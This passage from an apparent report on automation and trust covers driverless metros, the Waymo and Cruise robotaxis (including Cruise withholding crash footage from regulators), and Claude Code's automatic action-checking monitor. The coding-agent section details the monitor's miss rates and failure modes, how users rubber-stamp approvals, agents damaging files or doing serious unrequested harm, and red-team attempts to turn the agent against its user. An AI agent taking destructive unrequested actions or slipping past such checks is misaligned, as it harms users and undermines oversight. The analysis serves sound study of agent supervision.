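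WMATA reports better results on other measures. Average journey time fell from 25 minutes to 23.5, and operating costs fell from $13.25 to $12.38 per mile. No train in automatic mode had passed a red signal since the whole network switched to automatic operation on 15 June 2025. Manual driving is not a fair comparison for the red-signal result, because people drive in the harder conditions. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Red Signal Overrun Eastern Market Station* (2026) notes that operators drive by hand in rail yards, in severe weather and when trains in both directions share one track.

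### The dispute over removing operators

In 2026 WMATA's board approved a $913 million plan to modernise the Red Line, with platform doors and a gradual move towards trains without operators (FOX 5 DC, *WMATA board approves plan aimed at automating trains*). New signalling would replace much of the old train detection. The network still has more than 3,500 track circuits from the 1970s and 1980s (WMATA, *Rail Modernization Program*, 2026).

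Amalgamated Transit Union (ATU) Local 689, which represents the operators, wants WMATA to catch up on repairs and reduce overruns first. The local argues in *Union Critical of WMATA Plan to Ignore State of Good Repair* that past disasters would have been far worse without staff on board. The national union calls operators "the first responders during emergencies". In London, opponents of driverless trains similarly point out that many Underground tunnels lack escape routes, so someone has to lead passengers out.

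Local 689's president, Raymond Jackson, gives the 2009 collision as an example. He told People's World's *Transit union’s D.C. local slams ‘dangerous’ driverless trains plan* that the operator of the second train, Jeanice McMillan, saved lives by applying the emergency brakes. Even late braking can matter, because a train's energy depends on the square of its speed. Slowing from 55 to 45 mph removes

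1 − (45 ÷ 55)² ≈ 0.33, or a third of the energy.

It is much harder to establish how many people this saved in 2009. An accident in Taichung, Taiwan, supports the union's argument more directly. In May 2023 a construction crane fell onto the track ahead of a stationary driverless train, which then set off and hit it. Attendants had alerted the control centre, but applying the brakes from there would have taken about 20 seconds. A driver looking ahead could have not started the train. Automatic obstacle detection might also have prevented the collision.

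People can also make matters worse when they take over from a failed system. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, both control computers on a driverless train failed, and a driver came aboard to take it to the depot. The driver went the wrong way and hit another train, injuring 213 people. Train protection did not intervene because the train no longer appeared in the system after its computers failed. The driver had to take over when the usual safeguard was missing, the situation Bainbridge warned about.

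WMATA's general manager, Randy Clarke, says the Red Line plan "is not about getting rid of employees" and that automation "doesn't mean less staff". He emphasises platform doors, which would keep people off the track. Trains had already hit ten people that year, seven of them fatally, according to Washingtonian. This is a strong argument for the doors, but WMATA could install them and keep its operators. The case for removing operators depends more on cost, frequency and consistent driving. Jackson complained that WMATA had gone ahead without talking to the union. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since the union is protecting jobs and WMATA wants to run trains more cheaply.

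The current equipment is some way from running unattended. During a software test in November 2025, a train registered the wrong distance to a station and stopped, and the operator had to press a button to restart it. On another run, the train stopped short of its mark. Both faults would matter more with no staff and with platform doors, which line up with the train's doors only if it stops within about half a metre of the right place. A commission spokesperson told FOX 5 DC (*WMATA to vote on budget plan that includes Red Line automation*) that the next level of automation would need its own safety certification before it could carry passengers.

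## Robotaxis: Waymo and Cruise

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, then mostly owned by General Motors (GM), both carried passengers through San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. Robotaxis share the street with pedestrians and human drivers, so engineers cannot close off the route as they do for a driverless metro. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged an injured woman along the road, and the company did not tell regulators clearly what had happened. California suspended Cruise's permits, and GM closed the service the following year. Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, with about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to have on the same streets.

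### How the drivers came out of the cars

Two California agencies regulate robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use the roads. A company needs one permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to offer driverless cars to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses the taxi service, also in stages, from free rides with a driver aboard to paid rides without one. The stages work like confidence bootstrapping, except that a regulator decides when the company may expand.

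On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted 3 to 1 to let both companies charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire chief had objected that robotaxis kept getting in the way of emergency crews. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet.

According to Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Waymo had reported to the California Public Utilities Commission about a million miles of driverless pilot service, and Cruise about three-quarters of a million miles of pilot and regular service. Cruise crashed more often per mile, but the crash counts included very minor bumps.

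Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, later compared only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. They judged that the robotaxi was, or may have been, the main contributor in 9 of Cruise's 41 driverless crashes and 10 of Waymo's 64. A difference that small could easily be chance. The crash reports gave regulators no clear sign that Cruise would lose its permits within weeks.

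### The collision of 2 October 2023

At about 9:30 that evening, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the road near Market Street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The driver fled. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath.

Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over, as Cruise had designed it to do after a minor crash. This mistake did the most damage to the company. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at less than 8 mph, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

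Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that a side camera had captured the woman's legs, but the software had not tracked them as part of a person. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would have checked before driving on.

As a safeguard, Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after a collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But pulling over is only safe if the car correctly detects what it has hit. In November, about five weeks after the accident, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaved after a collision.

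### What Cruise showed and told regulators

By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate its response. Cruise met that day with officials, including some from the DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. Staff planned to play the video without explaining it. In some meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and nobody from Cruise pointed it out.

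Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The company had told reporters that its car braked hard after the other driver hit the woman, and it did not correct this account after it learned more.

The DMV said Cruise had shown it footage only up to the first stop, and that the DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its main stated reasons were that the cars were unsafe for the public to use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later.

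Quinn Emanuel did not find that staff had set out to deceive anyone. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Federal prosecutors went further, and Cruise admitted to them that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. All three official penalties were for what the company had reported or withheld:

| Date | Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
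| June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | A false report |

Losing the permits harmed Cruise far more than these sums, which were small compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the company. Cruise never resumed driverless rides, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the service, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

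The DMV might have suspended Cruise's permits even if the company had described the dragging on the first day, because the agency also objected to the driving. After the collision with the fire engine, which nobody had concealed, the DMV only reduced the fleet. But that crash was less serious, so the comparison is weak evidence at best that the omission led to the suspension. A regulator that relies on a company's own recordings has an additional reason to act when the company leaves something out, because it can no longer be sure what else is missing. The cameras had kept a good audit trail, but Cruise controlled who saw it, whereas investigators of an airliner crash would have taken the recorder themselves.

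RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that the backlash from a crash could stop the whole industry. In San Francisco, the backlash stopped only Cruise, while Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo reports. The approximate 95% confidence intervals leave out uncertainty in the human crash rate, so they are somewhat too narrow.

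| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo's reduction in serious crashes has been stable as its mileage has grown. The reported reduction was 91% over nearly 100 million miles (eWeek, *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, 2025) and 94% over 220 million (Waymo, 2026). Most of the miles are recent, so the averages mainly describe newer software, although they still combine many versions.

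The reduction in injury crashes is greatest where vehicles cross paths. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 404. Waymo also had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, which numbered 88 compared with an expected 169 and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

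In most of those crashes, someone else probably ran into the robotaxi. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, another vehicle struck a Waymo 13 times and a Waymo struck another vehicle twice. Waymo's rate of striking the vehicle ahead was 91% below that of human drivers. Its rate of being struck from behind was 40% lower, but the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. A robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly can help cause a crash even when the other vehicle runs into it.

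### How the human benchmark works

Human drivers do not report every crash, so comparing robotaxis with them requires an estimate of the unreported crashes. Waymo starts with police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, limited to passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human-driven cars appears once in the records but involves two drivers. Nationally, there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi's crash rate with the lower figure would make it look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

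Two adjustments matter most. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of a city where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be

1,024 × 0.68 ≈ 696,

and the reduction would be

1 − 183 ÷ 696 ≈ 74%.

The correction therefore accounts for 8 percentage points of an 82% reduction. Waymo makes no such correction in its comparisons of airbag deployments or serious injuries.

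The figures for human drivers also include people who are drunk, tired or distracted, and people in old cars. They are the right benchmark for whether robotaxis make today's roads safer, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes how the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims instead. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

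### Who has checked the figures

Waymo's methods have passed peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, but the company's own employees wrote the papers. The most recent is Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. They found that injury crashes at intersections were 96% less frequent than with human drivers, with an interval of 87% to 99%, and that none of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent. The update to 271.3 million miles uses the same methods but has not been peer-reviewed at a journal. Waymo also publishes the mileage and the crash reports' ID numbers, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

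The best outside check is a preprint, submitted to a journal, by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. The three researchers read the robotaxi reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They kept 159 of 736 crashes and were unsure about 79 of those they kept.

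From 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06, with an interval of 60% to 75%. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called the result "a key milestone for earning public trust".

In San Francisco, IIHS found a reduction of only 35%. One likely reason is that it used human crashes from the whole urban area without giving extra weight to the busy districts where Waymo operates. It also counted crashes without injuries, and in San Francisco Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 76% lower. IIHS found three crashes with cyclists, slightly more per mile than for human drivers, but that is too few to establish a difference in either direction.

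Empty cars also explain some of the reduction in injuries. Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo points out that its crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as its crashes with injuries.

### Why deaths are the hardest question

Americans die in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, in the figures for 2013 used by Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse:

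n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo now drives about 4 million miles a week, enough to cover that distance in 16 months, and its total must have passed 275 million miles in July 2026.

Waymo's cars were involved in two fatal crashes over those miles. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. That September in Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another vehicle hit him. The Waymos appear to have done little wrong, but the human death rate includes such crashes, so a comparison that ignores fault has to include them too. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million. At its present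 pace, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027 if nobody else died in a crash involving its cars.

The national rate is also a poor match for city streets. In the areas IIHS studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced 1.1 fatal crashes on average. It had none, but the chance of that with ordinary human drivers is

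e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.33, or one in three.

Measuring the death rate precisely takes far longer than showing that it is acceptable. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as safe as human drivers would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate its death rate to within 20%. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would take 42 years to drive that far.

Waymo does not publish a comparison for deaths alone because its cars have driven too few miles. It combines deaths with serious injuries, and it has also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In these simulations, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, since speed and alcohol contribute to both. That would not hold if robotaxis had a rare and unusually deadly fault of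 their own, which an average over ordinary crashes would not reveal in advance.

### Checks that do not depend on the crash rate

Waymo decides whether new software is ready before that software has driven any miles without a human driver. The company says it tests each version against set criteria and makes a safety case for operating without a driver. Crash statistics later provide a check on that reasoning. Waymo's own staff decide whether to release the software, which gives the public less assurance than the independent assessment of a metro's train protection system.

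Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. At first they had to report almost any contact, which filled the database with trivial incidents. In June 2025 the agency raised the threshold to roughly what human drivers must report. Companies still do not have to report their mileage. Among the robotaxi operators covered in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for the others. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all companies, but a company could have the same mix as human drivers and still crash ten times as often.

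Companies also black out parts of their reports, sometimes the whole description. The IIHS president, David Harkey, said the reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

Some states tightened their rules in 2026. Texas, which had let companies operate without a state permit, began to require one in May. A California law that took effect in July lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV. In September 2025, before the law took effect, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver.

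Remote staff are another safeguard. A Waymo that encounters something confusing can request information from a person, but the car keeps driving itself. An outside auditor has confirmed that this arrangement follows industry practice. In early 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 of these agents were on duty at a time, for some 3,000 cars. They cannot watch every car or take over at once, so the cars operate unattended. Cruise had similar staff, and its chief executive said in 2023 that they were helping its cars 2% to 4% of the time. Yet in the federal data, Cruise's driverless cars appear as having a remote operator or assistant, and Waymo's as having none.

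Remote help had worked for Waymo when its cars needed help at different times, but it can fail when a single event makes many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymos sent requests for confirmation before crossing. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

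### Waymo's own incidents and recalls

A car company must recall vehicles that have a safety defect. For a robotaxi this usually means a software update, which the company may have installed before it files the recall. Waymo recalled cars four times in 2024 and 2025:

| Recall | Cars | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck while it was on tow |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole in an alley |
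| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars passed stopped school buses |

Crash statistics can miss dangerous faults. American drivers must stop when a school bus lets children on or off, but the Austin school district counted 19 occasions in a few months when a Waymo drove past a stopped bus, at least five of them after the company had updated its software. No child was hurt, so these incidents did not affect the injury rate, but a car that repeatedly passes stopped buses may eventually hit a child. The average injury rate and the specific fault are separate evidence, as they were with the Boeing 737 MAX, so a regulator can reasonably demand a repair even when a company's average injury rate is excellent.

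In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The company said the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Waymo contacted NHTSA the same day. Federal investigators opened inquiries, and Waymo kept operating. The case differs from Cruise's in too many ways to show what effect prompt disclosure had. The most important difference is that, by Waymo's account, the child stood up and walked to the pavement, so nobody was under the car when it pulled over.

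Other incidents caused more anger than the statistics would suggest. After a Waymo killed a well-known neighbourhood cat in San Francisco in October 2025, a member of the city's governing board called for residents to get a vote on driverless cars. eWeek described the protests alongside the 91% reduction in serious crashes. CBT News reported in 2026 that Waymo was still entering new cities "despite a string of recent recalls".

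### Whether riding makes people trust robotaxis

Most Americans remain wary of self-driving vehicles. In a survey published in early 2025 by the motoring organisation AAA, about six in ten drivers were afraid to ride in one, and 13% said they would trust one to carry them, up from 9% a year before. More than half said they would not choose to take a robotaxi. The Cruise crash changed what regulators allowed but had little visible effect on national opinion. The share of drivers who were afraid had risen from 55% to 68% between 2022 and early 2023, months before the crash, and was slightly lower in the first survey after it.

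GrowSF, a San Francisco political group that favours robotaxis, found that 44% of the city's voters supported them in September 2023 and 67% in July 2025. Support rose even though a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian in the city. The polls covered voters in general, so the increase cannot be explained by trusting people choosing to ride. It could come from seeing the cars every day, from Waymo's safety record or from Cruise's departure. Both polls predate the cat's death, the school bus recall and the power cut.

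People who have ridden are much more positive. J.D. Power, a consumer research company, found that 76% of them were confident in fully automated vehicles, compared with 20% of the general public. Suppose that riding changes nobody's mind. For the figures to differ this much, confident people would have to be

(0.76 ÷ 0.20) ÷ (0.24 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 13

times as likely to ride as everyone else. That is a large factor, but not an absurd one when more than half of drivers say they would refuse, and when robotaxis run mainly in cities whose residents may be more comfortable with technology. Riding probably raises trust as well. The survey cannot show by how much, because it did not ask the same people before their first trip.

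Passengers took 15 million Waymo rides in 2025, which shows considerable reliance, but a few frequent riders can account for many of those trips. The ride count also excludes people on the street who never chose to depend on the cars, including the pedestrians regulators are meant to protect.

A better test was possible in San Francisco, where Waymo admitted riders from a waiting list until June 2024. Nearly 300,000 people had signed up by then. Since they all wanted to ride, a survey comparing those already admitted with those still waiting could have separated the effect of riding from the effect of wanting to ride, as long as Waymo had not admitted the keenest people first.

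## Coding agents that run without step-by-step approval

Users of a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and changes software, can decide whether it must ask before each action, whereas robotaxi passengers have no say in how closely anyone supervises the car. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic replaced step-by-step approval with an automatic check as the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. By then, many users had stopped reading the approval requests or switched them off. In Anthropic's own test, the check stopped 89% of planted dangerous commands, while people stopped 14%.

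### What a user can hand over

The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits code, runs commands and tests the result until it finishes or gets stuck. In the approximately 400,000 Claude Code sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), one message from the user led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred.

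Some of these actions leave no trace in the finished code. A command can delete data, and opening a file can expose a password, so a user who reads only the code may never learn of the harm. Users of Claude Code have four main ways to control what it does:

| Setting | Who decides whether an action runs | When the agent needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The user, one request at a time | Before every file change or command |
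| Approve a plan | The user, for the task as a whole | Before the work begins |
| Automatic check | A second program | When the check keeps blocking the agent, or the agent has a question |
| Checks off | Nobody | Only if the agent has a question |

Users also combine these settings, for instance by approving most actions by hand but letting the agent run tests without asking. An agent that asks before each action cannot run unattended, because it waits for an answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) says the company offered the automatic check partly because users could not "kick off a large task and walk away".

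### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

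Both figures can rise because refusing a request and interrupting the agent are both ways to stop a bad action. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they seldom need to interrupt the agent while it is working. Once they turn approvals off, they can stop a bad action only by interrupting.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose users interrupt a fixed share m of turns when they approve by hand and a share a when they do not. Then

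0.8m + 0.2a = 5% and 0.6m + 0.4a = 9%, so m = 1% and a = 21%.

Switching to automatic approval would explain the whole rise in interruptions only if users interrupted 21 times as often after switching. Experienced users probably interrupt more for other reasons too, such as giving the agent harder tasks.

Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. Users who interrupted were watching at that moment, but their reasons had little to do with danger. The most common reasons were that the agent lacked technical information or needed correcting (32%) and that it was slow or doing too much (17%). In the 91% of turns without an interruption, the data don't show whether the user was watching.

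The figures also compare different people. Users who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the rate among those who remained. New users started with manual approval, so some of the change may reflect people finding the setting they had wanted all along.

Anthropic's study also measured the turn length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded. Between October 2025 and January 2026, it grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. If users were handing over more simply because the agent had become more capable, this length should have jumped with each model Anthropic released during that time, but it grew smoothly. Anthropic concluded that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

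Capability may still have mattered, with a delay. A new model is more capable on the day it appears, but users need weeks to see how well it performs, and some take longer than others. If people respond to the results they have seen, growth should be smooth. Better software around the model and more ambitious tasks could also produce smooth growth. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

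### Approving without reading

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of the requests they still received. A quarter of interactive sessions began with checks turned off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that setting or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

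A high approval rate does not by itself show that people were careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99.9% of commands. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which is more telling because it shows they were willing to refuse when they had an opinion.

Users have opinions about plans because they still do most of the planning. In the sessions Anthropic analysed, they made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Plans are also easier to read. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval requests show a raw command on a single line, which gives users less to judge by than a plan or a list of changes. However, many users who reject a plan may just prefer another approach, and a plan may not mention a command that later does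 damage.

Independent surveys found the same habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 107 others about permissions. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved by default. One interviewee said having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

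Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The share was similar among developers who carefully read the agent's code (61%) and those who did not (67%), and the difference could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than the rest (70% versus 43%). This link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Without that adjustment, the link might have reflected heavy users both hearing of more problems and reviewing fewer requests closely.

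Developers with well-calibrated trust would give an agent more freedom in harmless work than in risky work. But in the same survey, the kind of work explained only 2% of the variation in how much autonomy developers granted, while differences between developers explained 28%. Some supervised closely whatever the task, and others hardly supervised at all.

All of this is evidence that users rely on agents, but it is doubtful evidence of trust, because a person who approves the two-hundredth request of the day may believe the agent is safe or may just be tired. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. Some of these users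 accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session.

### The automatic check and the test behind it

Before an action runs, a second language model compares it with what the user asked for and blocks it if it seems destructive, irreversible or outside what the user has authorised. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it goes back to manual approval.

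Anthropic offered this check as an option in March 2026 and made it the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August. Large organisations got more time so that their administrators could review the change. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions enable the check by default on every plan, at least in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Anthropic designed the safeguard, arranged the tests and decided that the results were good enough. Unlike the operators of driverless trains and robotaxis, it did not need a regulator's approval.

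For the main test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The firm recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to the automatic check.

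| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the check stopped 89.0%. Using both would have stopped

(937 + 6) ÷ 1,053 ≈ 89.6%,

so the human adds six commands, or about half a percentage point.

The testers helped least with the commands that the check missed. They caught only 5% of those, compared with 15% of the commands that the check also caught. If the testers and the check had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. Littlewood and Strigini warned of the same problem with programs written by separate teams. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks, because many testers may have seen the same command and Anthropic does not report how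 many different commands it used.

Testers also became less attentive during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The check performed equally well throughout.

### How much the test can bear

Anthropic sells the agent and gains when people let it work for longer, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if the command ran, so they probably took less care than someone whose own files were at risk. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The gap is wide enough to remain even if these effects were fairly large, since people who stopped five times as many commands as the testers did would still have stopped only 68%.

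The finding that a person adds almost nothing is less robust, because it depends on how little these people noticed. An engineer who caught half of the commands that the check missed would have stopped another 58. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, written when the feature was new, said the switch was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

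That earlier account also describes a harder test, using 52 dangerous actions that the agent had attempted during real work. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

The check's first stage is stricter on its own. It missed only 6.6% of those 52 actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, or about one in 12, while the full check blocked 0.4%, or one in 250. Like the designers of the fighter pilots' collision avoidance system, Anthropic accepted more misses to avoid nuisance activations.

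In the main test, the check let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and in unattended operation nobody is there to catch them. Total harm also depends on how much more people use their agents. The testers approved 910 dangerous commands and the check allowed 116, so agents would have to take nearly eight times as many actions for the same number of dangerous commands to run. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions, but that does not mean it does nine times as much work. Teams and businesses that adopted the check produced about 25% more batches of finished code, an increase far too small to cancel the benefit.

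Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. In May and June 2026, it had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting records from a company's live database.

Users chose their own setting, and some based the choice on how dangerous the work was. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto whom Vorwerck interviewed, uses the automatic check for most work but approves each action by hand when the agent touches live systems. If others do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents however well people review the agent's actions. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it can't show how often harm occurs in either setting.

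Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run some of the tests. The firm made 720 attempts to turn the agent against its user, and none succeeded with the check on. These were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so they are weaker evidence than 720 independent attempts. Even with the check off, fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the result is mostly evidence about the models rather than the check.

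In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests do not keep people safe, but pointed to the 11% and asked for more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could cause harm. Isolation still works when the user and the check are both wrong about a command. Anthropic agrees that isolation is safe, but says it takes more upkeep because users have to configure each new thing the agent may do.

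### When people review more carefully

People can do much better than the testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of these.

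In another group, a model approved the actions it considered safe and passed the rest to the participant. This group blocked 53.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model had flagged all seven actions, so they ran only when a participant approved them. If the model had blocked everything it flagged, none of the seven would have run, but neither would three of the 11 actions that the task required.

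Yan's participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers because they handled few requests, all in plain language, in sessions of about 11 minutes. Not all of their approvals were mistakes, since a participant might want an airport lounge. A third group could set rules in advance, but most of its members chose to have the assistant ask them, and the group blocked only about 40% of the seven actions. They felt as much in control as the other participants, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how well a safeguard protects them.

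Outside experiments, users seem to reserve their attention for actions they cannot undo. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment. Evan Magnussen of the healthcare company Garner Health told Vorwerck that he does not let the agent send messages on his behalf. Anthropic chose the companies in Vorwerck's article, so they are probably satisfied customers, but they still kept some decisions for themselves.

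Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy and analysed 175 answers. Of these, 66% mentioned more reliable work, 35% seeing what the agent was doing and why, 34% limiting what it could access, and 19% being able to undo its mistakes. In total, 59% mentioned at least one of the last three, which are safeguards, so for most developers greater capability alone would not be enough.

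### Whether agents push people out of oversight

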